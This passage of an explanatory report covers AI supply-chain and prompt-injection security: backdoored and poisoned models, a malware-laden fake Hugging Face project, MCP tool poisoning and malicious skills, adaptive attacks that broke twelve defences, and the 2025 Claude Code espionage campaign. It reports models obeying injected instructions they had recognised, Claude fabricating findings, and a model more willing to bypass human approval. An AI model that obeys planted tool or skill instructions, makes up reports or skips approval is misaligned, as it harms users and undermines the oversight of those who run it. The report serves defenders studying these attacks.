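A company could therefore try out a contractor's data, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor itself by mixing in its own harmless examples. It should test the model trained on the final mixture, though the test will still miss the backdoor unless a test prompt mentions Michael. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing names, templates and other marks of the data's origin before mixing, but they have not tested this. Their results come mainly from two small language models and poisoned data they made themselves. The clean data also has to resemble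 the poisoned data for the backdoor to work. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

### Backdoors in downloaded models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets whatever behavior it learned in training, including any backdoors. Katie Paxton-Fear's experiment showed that planting a backdoor can take few resources. Tanveer (2026) demonstrates in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker can even skip the training and edit the weights directly.

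Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for such models in February. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets a model to reproduce text memorised in training, picks out suspicious phrases, and scores each one as a possible trigger. It needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they only reach over the internet. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

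These are good results, but the scanner depends on the model producing text related to its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues ran a broader test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data and a clean copy of the model for comparison. The simplest method worked best. It inserted some 24,000 candidate words and word fragments into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. More elaborate searches, which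 used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, never found it.

Even this test was somewhat easier than a real defender's task, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. An attacker may pick a long or unusual phrase that nobody would think to try. A high score also doesn't prove that somebody planted a trigger, since some models misbehave in response to almost anything. Some backdoors have no trigger word. One group of models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and a defender who didn't already suspect this would have little chance of finding it.

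Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method failed on some backdoors designed to evade it. Tanveer recommends using scans to decide which models need a closer look. A company can reasonably reject a model because of a scan but, as Tanveer warns, shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that the model is safe.

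### The fake OpenAI project

Criminals do not need a backdoor in the weights if they can persuade people to run ordinary malware that comes with a model. Hugging Face is a popular website for sharing models, and in May 2026 one of its most popular projects was a trap. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is the account of the researchers who found it. (It was a different event from the breach of Hugging Face in July, the subject of Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).)

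The attackers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, and added an instruction to run start.bat or loader.py. The loader first printed fake training output to look genuine. Then a function that supposedly verified the download turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored there, the attackers could change it without editing the project on Hugging Face.

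On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. Login cookies can let a thief into an account even if the owner uses two-factor authentication. On Mac and Linux, the command failed silently. HiddenLayer advised Windows users who had run any of the files to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it.

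The project topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the accounts that liked the project, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate how many people were infected, and the project's popularity was a poor guide to its safety. Hugging Face removed the project after HiddenLayer reported it.

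Users could have caught this attack by looking for the link on OpenAI's own site or by reading the loader. A scan of the weights for backdoors would have missed it, because the malicious code was in a script and most of that code was not on Hugging Face.

### Poisoned tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is the common standard for connecting tools to agents. Each tool comes from a program called a server, which may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. The agent requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. The harness copies this information into the model's context.

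Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the instructions are present from the start of the session, before the agent opens any email.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the attack with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read the user's MCP settings and a private login key, pass their contents along in an extra input called "sidenote", and talk about the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files. The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, which sent the files to the malicious server. Cursor showed a permission dialog first, but it did not display the full input, so the user could not see the key.

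In another demonstration, the attack worked without the agent using the malicious adding tool. The tool's description claimed that a trusted email tool would work only if all messages went to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs also warned about "rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it.

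Invariant Labs sold protection against such attacks, but later work supports its main point. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents. The 12 include OpenAI's plain programming interface, for comparison. In each test, the agent had an ordinary task, five legitimate tools, a folder containing a planted secret, and a connection to a malicious server. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker or a request reached the attacker's address.

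The attacks succeeded in 2,113 tests, or 22.9% of those that gave a result. In 255 of these successes, the planted secret reached the attacker's address. That figure understates the danger because many of the malicious tools only recorded the agent's call and didn't send anything on.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
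| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Nine of the 12 frameworks scored between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none had a deliberate defence. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it happens to reject two tools with the same name. The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but the 45 attacks were based on published techniques, and similar ones may have been in the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely failed, but in four of its ten failures it identified the prompt injection and still followed it.

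Some attacks also become less effective during long tasks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAL* that simple tool poisoning weakens as the agent takes more steps, although their optimised version kept working.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the program using the tools should review their calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, said its library was meant to pass tool information along unchanged. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Each answer makes some sense on its own, since the developers of a library that passes messages along can't know which ones its users want. Together, though, the answers leave the checking to the company that builds the agent, which may assume somebody else is doing it.

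Websites can also offer tools to visiting agents through a newer protocol, WebMCP. Web pages often run scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and a malicious one can change the tools an agent sees. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a script register a fake tool under a real tool's name before the real one loaded. The attack worked every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user's task then usually failed, which might have made the user suspicious. A fake tool that was merely described as a required step worked in 59% of runs, but the agent still finished the task in 81%, so the user had less reason for suspicion.

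### Skills and code libraries

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. People share skills on public marketplaces, and several groups have searched these marketplaces for malicious ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630, and a single actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 134,934 skills and found 82 malicious ones that hid their purpose.

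Some marketplaces are much worse than these averages suggest. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub and notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names. The studies use different definitions and dates, so their counts are not directly comparable.

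Most of these attacks use old techniques in a new form. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they came mainly from a few large campaigns. But agents make such attacks easier to disguise. An attacker can label password theft in a skill "authentication setup", so that it looks like part of the user's task. One skill, project-init, made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

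Unlike model weights, a skill contains instructions and scripts that a buyer can read before installing it. But a harmless-looking skill can include instructions for the agent to download a second, malicious one, so the buyer also has to check what the skill downloads.

Code libraries have had the same problem for longer. HiddenLayer linked the server behind the fake OpenAI project to an earlier attack that used a lookalike package on npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries. A company can check a library's exact name, keep to a fixed version, and look up its known flaws, but these steps will not reveal unreported malicious code already in that version.

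### What each remedy would have stopped

Signing lets a publisher attach a code to a file, so that anyone can check who published it and whether it has changed since. A provenance record lists what went into a model or program and who altered it along the way. Vetting means that a marketplace inspects what people upload. They would have helped against different attacks:

| Attack | Signing | Provenance records | Marketplace vetting |
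|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned web pages | No | No, but they could help trace affected models | No |
| Backdoor planted by a model's own publisher | No | Only if the publisher's record is honest | Sometimes, with a scanner |
| Fake OpenAI project | Yes, if users insisted on OpenAI's signature | Yes, if users checked the origin | Possibly |
| Poisoned adding tool | No | No | Sometimes |
| Tool changed after approval | Yes, if the agent rejects unapproved changes | Only if someone checks the new version | Only if the marketplace checks every update |
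| Malicious skill under its author's own name | No | No | Often |

Signing works best against impostors. It does not help if the attacker is the publisher, because attackers can sign their own work. A signature on the fake project's files also would not have covered the command that the loader fetched from another site.

Invariant Labs and Shaikh and Montaruli both recommend storing a fingerprint of each approved tool description and raising an alert if the description changes. This would stop a rug pull, but it would also produce a lot of alerts, because PromptArmor found that connectors change often. An administrator who gets several alerts a day may start approving changes without reading them, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for tools that can send data or change files.

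Vetting has a mixed record. Marketplaces removed all of the 157 malicious skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* reported to them. But *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously unreported ones in three marketplaces that claimed to have security checks. Its scanner flagged 620 skills and human reviewers confirmed 400 of them, so a marketplace that used it would still need people to weed out false alarms. Hugging Face might have caught the fake project sooner, because six projects on another account had carried a nearly identical loader since 24 April.

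Automatic checks of tool descriptions are even weaker. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they legitimately mentioned another tool. Attacks got past it by using another language, phrasing the command as a company policy, or putting it in the tool's output.

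None of the remedies protects against a backdoor in a model from a developer the company has good reason to trust. The company still has to rely on limiting what its assistant can open and send to guard against such a backdoor.

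## Testing whether a defence works

Limiting what the assistant can open and send makes it less useful, so the company may prefer to buy something that stops attacks, such as a filter that scans incoming email for planted instructions. Even if the seller truthfully says the filter blocks 99% of attacks, the company can learn very little from that figure without knowing which attacks the seller tried and whether the people who wrote them had a chance to adapt them to the filter.

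### How a test produces a number

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. Researchers often measure it with *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces for agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. The workplaces are a bank, a travel-booking service, a team chat, and an office with email, calendar and files. Each of the over 900 tests combines a user's task, such as forwarding a summary of unread email to a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as getting a copy of the calendar. The tester puts the attacker's text where a stranger's text would normally appear, for instance in the body of an email, and lets the agent work. Ordinary code then checks the simulated workplace to see, for example, whether money moved or an email went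 out.

A good test also records how many tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, because a filter that deleted every email would reduce the attack success rate to zero but also stop the agent from doing any task that depends on email.

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, and many researchers have tested their defences only against these. The AgentDojo paper says the benchmark is "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", because it is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. The standard attack is a message written as if it came from the user, which greets the model by name and tells it to do another task before the one it was given. A filter can learn to recognise this style and still be poor at detecting other attacks.

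Newer models seem to have learned AgentDojo's standard attack too. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted the attack in ten tasks and ran each task four times per model. In one task, the user wants to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner, and the planted text is in the subject line of the friend's payment. None of the models obeyed the standard attack, but they did act on plainer instructions in the same places.

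Old attacks can therefore make a useless product look excellent. The standard attack succeeds against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time when the model has no added defence. A seller could put a filter that does nothing in front of that model and truthfully report that 99.7% of the attacks failed.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces and improved by repeated tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, used such attacks on 12 published defences of very different kinds. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The other ten address prompt injection.

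The attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to write the next batch. The four families of attack differ in how they produce new texts. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes in wording would help, so they need access to the weights. In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes the texts and the researchers train it on the scores. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most successful texts without further training. In the fourth family, the texts came from over 500 people who took part in an online competition.

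| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
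| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

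AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

The successful attacks help explain why these defences failed. Some attacks on trained models imitated messages from the system, which the training had not taught the models to distrust. Attacks on the detectors often looked like routine company policies, such as a rule that staff must delete a temporary file after moving a meeting. A detector that flagged all such text would also flag many genuine policies. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still worth having against unsophisticated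 attackers.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests for different defences and picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed. They also gave their attackers advantages that a criminal may lack. The search attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, and the researchers put no tight limit on computing power. They defend this as normal practice in security, where designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The human results weaken the objection that the attacks relied on unrealistic advantages. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario with limited information about the defences. But the 500 participants made many attempts, and a small company might never face that much effort.

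### A cheaper attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested whether an attacker with few resources could also succeed. The attacker can write to one place the agent will read, such as a hotel review. It doesn't know which defence the agent uses, and learns only whether each attempt worked. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviews the five best attempts so far, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes new ones, for up to six rounds.

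Adapting the attacks undid much of the protection that filters appeared to give GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard let through none of the ready-made attacks but 28.0% of the adaptive ones. DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove suspicious passages, let through 12.6% of the ready-made attacks and 33.4% of the adaptive ones, and ProtectAI let through 7.2% and 15.4%. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text it needed.

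How much the user's request specified made a large difference. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" is fully specified. With "Pay the bill in this file", the amount and the recipient come from the file, and with "do all the tasks on my to-do list", the action comes from the list as well. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks on fully specified requests and 54.2% where the user had delegated the choice of action (64% in the first version of the paper). An attacker who can edit the to-do list only has to add another task. The new task looks like the others, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions won't detect it.

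GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the effect was weaker on some others. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. The study is good evidence that testing with fixed attacks overstates protection, but a company shouldn't expect the same percentages from its own assistant. The attacker also needs to see whether each attempt worked, and someone emailing a stranger's assistant usually can't see that. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their memory-poisoning study by practising on their own copy of an agent.

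### From one try to a hundred

Even a defence with a genuinely low attack success rate can fail if the attacker keeps trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a defence lets through 1% of attacks and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the defence would have to let through no more than about one attack in 10,000.

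The formula is useful as a warning, but its predictions are often inaccurate. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

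The likely reason for the gap is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of succeeding against half of a company's agents and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 1%. If every agent had that rate, the chance of breaking into a random agent within 100 tries would be 63%. Here it is only 43%, because more tries do nothing against the second half. The setting can matter as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

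The formula sometimes understates the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first. If a thousand companies use the same model behind the same filter, one email that works against the first may work against all of them. On the other hand, a long series of failed attacks gives the defender time to notice and block the sender, which the formula also does not account for.

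### Recent figures from developers

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes unusually detailed results. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to hijack the models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. Anthropic also tested its probes, a safeguard that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it.

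| Model, with thinking enabled | Old attacker, no probes | New attacker, no probes | New attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The better attacker changed the models' ranking as well as their rates. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 under the old test but considerably less safe under the new one. Its low score on the old test therefore gave companies little reason to choose it.

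These rates are per attempt, and counting scenarios gives a different result. The old attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes switched on, the new attacker succeeded at least once in all 40. A seller could report whichever figure makes the defence look better, so a buyer should ask for both.

Anthropic regards this as a stress test. Shade trained on the same scenarios it later attacked, and most real attackers can't make 200 attempts unnoticed. But the test also revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit without special access. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as involving hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the new Shade went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful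 attack. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have made the product look much safer than it is.

In a test of browser agents with all safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The result is encouraging, but the testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models without adapting them to Fable 5.1.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* was based on an earlier result for Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the model would meet, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3% by the usual 95% standard, since 0.977^129 is about 5%. The result is even less reassuring because real attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

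Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. In Anthropic's tests of agents, however, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models did. Resisting injected instructions and refusing a malicious user are different abilities, so a good score on one is little evidence of the other.

Other developers' figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure means that 2.87% of attacks succeeded, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent tries. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is, by its own account, the only known benchmark in which any attacks on Google's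 Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded. PromptArmor has an interest in making its test look tough, but it is quite plausible that a model with a perfect record hasn't yet faced an attack that works against it.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to detect malicious text or to stop the model from complying with it. The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey such text and to limit the damage.

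The simplest way to do this is least privilege. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a strict version. The agent runs in a compartment managed by seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what each program may access). Every tool has its own channel, and the kernel blocks any call on a channel the compartment has no permission to use, even if an attacker gets the model to request it. In AgentDojo tests, the compartment alone barely changed the agent's behaviour and made it no more secure, so the protection depends on somebody withholding the right permissions.

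The hard part is deciding what each task needs. An email assistant might have to read a file for one request and send a message for the next. Two systems, Progent and DRIFT, use the user's request to decide which tool calls to allow. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, far below the rates for the filters. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to 7 percentage points. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 70.2% to 45.6%. DRIFT also relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker could try to fool that model.

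These systems resisted attacks well even when the user had delegated the choice of action, but sometimes they did so by restricting the agent too tightly. When the user asked for everything on a to-do list to be done, they often gave the agent read-only access. This makes the attacker's task fail, along with any of the user's own tasks that involve changing something.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates untrusted data from commands more thoroughly. It follows the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that one model plans without seeing what the tools return, while a second reads the untrusted text but makes no decisions.

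Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and email the total to the accounts department. The planning model receives only this request and the list of tools, and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the total and send it to accounts. Ordinary software runs the program, using the reading model to extract the total. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the company's policy before every tool call. If the invoice contains an instruction to send out the salary spreadsheet, it may influence the reading model, but that model has no tools, and no step in the program opens the spreadsheet.

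The reading model could still return a false total. CaMeL stops outside text from adding steps to the plan, but the existing steps can still use wrong data. If the employee had asked the assistant to pay the invoice, a false account number could have led it to send the money to a thief. To prevent this, the company would need another rule, such as paying only accounts already in its supplier records.

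Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't get it past CaMeL if the company has written its policies correctly. The same is true of ROPE, which allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. ROPE reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. Some of the researchers who developed ROPE also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test would be welcome.

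Another practical difficulty is that CaMeL's planner must know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program that handles the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions lacked this information and that the researchers had to add it to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but it may be more work for a company whose tools keep changing. Over a third of the connectors that PromptArmor tracked changed in about six weeks.

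The programs that CaMeL's planner writes are also hard to check. They are in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of that language prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow. One successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), uses temporal logic to verify plans before they run. Temporal logic is a formal way to state rules about the order of events.

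Human approval is the remaining option, and it suits tasks that are hard to specify in advance. AgentDojo has no person approving the agent's actions, so its results don't measure how much approval would help. Repeated attempts can also get past a person. An employee who misses one malicious request in 20 gives an attacker an even chance of success after 14 requests, if each is equally hard to spot. Approval also takes time, and employees may not read frequent requests, just as with frequent alerts. Approval works best for rare actions that nobody can undo, provided the employee sees the full details, such as the account number for a payment.

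The harness has to enforce human approval, because if a model can skip asking for it, the company is only relying on the model to behave well. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval, though less willing than Mythos 5.

### What an inspector could certify

An inspector can't certify that a model is immune to prompt injection because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken. The inspector can check much more about the software around the model. Suppose that software is meant to stop the email assistant from opening company files while a stranger's message is in its context. The inspector could replace the model with a simple program that requests every forbidden action, and check whether the software refuses. This test requires no clever attack texts, and its result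 doesn't depend on how persuasive future attackers are.

Testing whether a defence enforces its rule doesn't show whether the rule is right. An inspector could confirm that an agent's permissions work as written and miss that they are far too broad, as those in Amazon's default role for AgentCore agents were. Someone who understands the business has to judge whether the agent needs each permission.

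An inspector testing a filter or a model's own resistance can certify only what happened in that particular test. The certificate should name the version and settings of everything the customer will use, including any fallback models. It should describe the attacker, including what it knew and how many tries it had, and report the attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, as well as the defence's effect on ordinary tasks. Settings are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier results for Claude models "without thinking" came from runs with thinking turned on.

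A fixed pass mark for such tests would soon become meaningless. If a regulator had required an attack success rate below 5% in Anthropic's coding scenarios, Opus 5 would have passed at 2.68% against the old attacker and then failed at 90.93% against the better one, although nobody had changed the model. Testing only with the old attacker would not help, because developers can train models and filters to resist attacks they already know, so the score would improve while the real risk stayed the same or grew. Ma and colleagues expect their method to get stronger as the language models that write the attacks improve, so the same budget should buy a better attacker each year.

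A regulator could instead require a new adaptive test at set intervals and after any major change to the model, its tools or its safeguards. Formal technical standards are written too slowly to list the attacks, but they could specify how to run the test. Developers and governments already have some practice at working together on this. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), which reports on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Regular testing would be expensive, especially with skilled people as attackers, and a small company could hardly pay for it each time a supplier updated a model. It could more easily afford a check that its assistant can't send the salary spreadsheet to a stranger, whichever model is running.

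## Judging how much AI helps attackers

How much a company should spend on testing and protection depends partly on who is likely to attack it and what those attackers can do. Some attackers now use AI, and they threaten even organisations that don't use it.

Regulators need to judge the threat too. If AI mainly helps attackers exploit known flaws faster, requiring organisations to install patches quickly could prevent much of the harm. If AI finds flaws that nobody knew about, that requirement will help less, and the case for controlling who can use the most capable models is stronger.

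### With AI and without it

The sensible way to estimate how much AI helps attackers is to compare what the same attacker could do with and without it. Many published figures omit what the attacker could do without AI. An AI agent breaking into a server in an hour is less alarming if an older automated tool could have done it in ten minutes. Automated hacking is not new. Xu and colleagues point to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs found and exploited flaws without human help.

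The comparison has four parts, and each has a figure that people easily mistake for it:

| | What to compare | What people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from choosing a target to getting in | Requests per second |
| Cost | Money and staff time per successful break-in | The price of one attempt |
| Skill | Whether a less experienced person can now succeed | What an expert does with the same tool |
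| Novelty | Whether anyone knew of the flaw or method before | Whether the attacker's software is new |

AI can make break-ins cheaper even if it does each job worse. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a break-in costs c/p on average. Suppose a human team spends $5,000 on each target and gets into one in five, so that each break-in costs $25,000. An agent that costs $100 per target and gets into only one in 50 brings that down to $5,000. Its owner would do well to attack far more organisations, including small ones that were never worth a human's time. (These numbers are invented, since attackers don't publish their budgets.)

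Laboratory scores measure what a model can do under test conditions, often with ample computing power and nobody defending the network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking range, or simulated network, that the UK AI Security Institute has built, even though the range contained no planted flaw. On 1 December, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result is a good warning of what attackers may do once they have comparable models, but it does not measure how many have done so.

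Victims of real attacks rarely see the attacker's tools, which makes it hard to judge how much AI helped. For example, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI could confirm AI's involvement in $632 million of the $8.6 billion in reported losses to investment scams, or about 7%. iTnews takes the gap as a sign that most victims can't recognise AI, but it could also mean that most of the scammers didn't use any.

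### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

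The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless individually, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. Claude mapped the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of credentials and the final choice of what to take.

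Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If human effort limits how many targets a team can attack, and the AI does a share s of the work as well as people would, the same team can attack 1/(1 − s) times as many targets. That would be five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%.

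The true gain was probably smaller because Claude's work was unreliable and the operators had to check it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how long the group would have needed without Claude, so the speed-up is unknown.

The case shows much less about whether AI can substitute for attackers' skill or produce new kinds of attack. The group mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, and it had the money and skill to build its own software to coordinate them. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale. That prediction is reasonable, but a state-sponsored team's success is poor evidence for it.

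Outside researchers also doubted Anthropic's account. It was hard to check because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that other defenders can search for in their own records. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do so much of what they asked when the same models frustrate everybody else. Others compared Claude to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has made attacks easier for many years without transforming them. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders, and its account ends by recommending that they use more of it.

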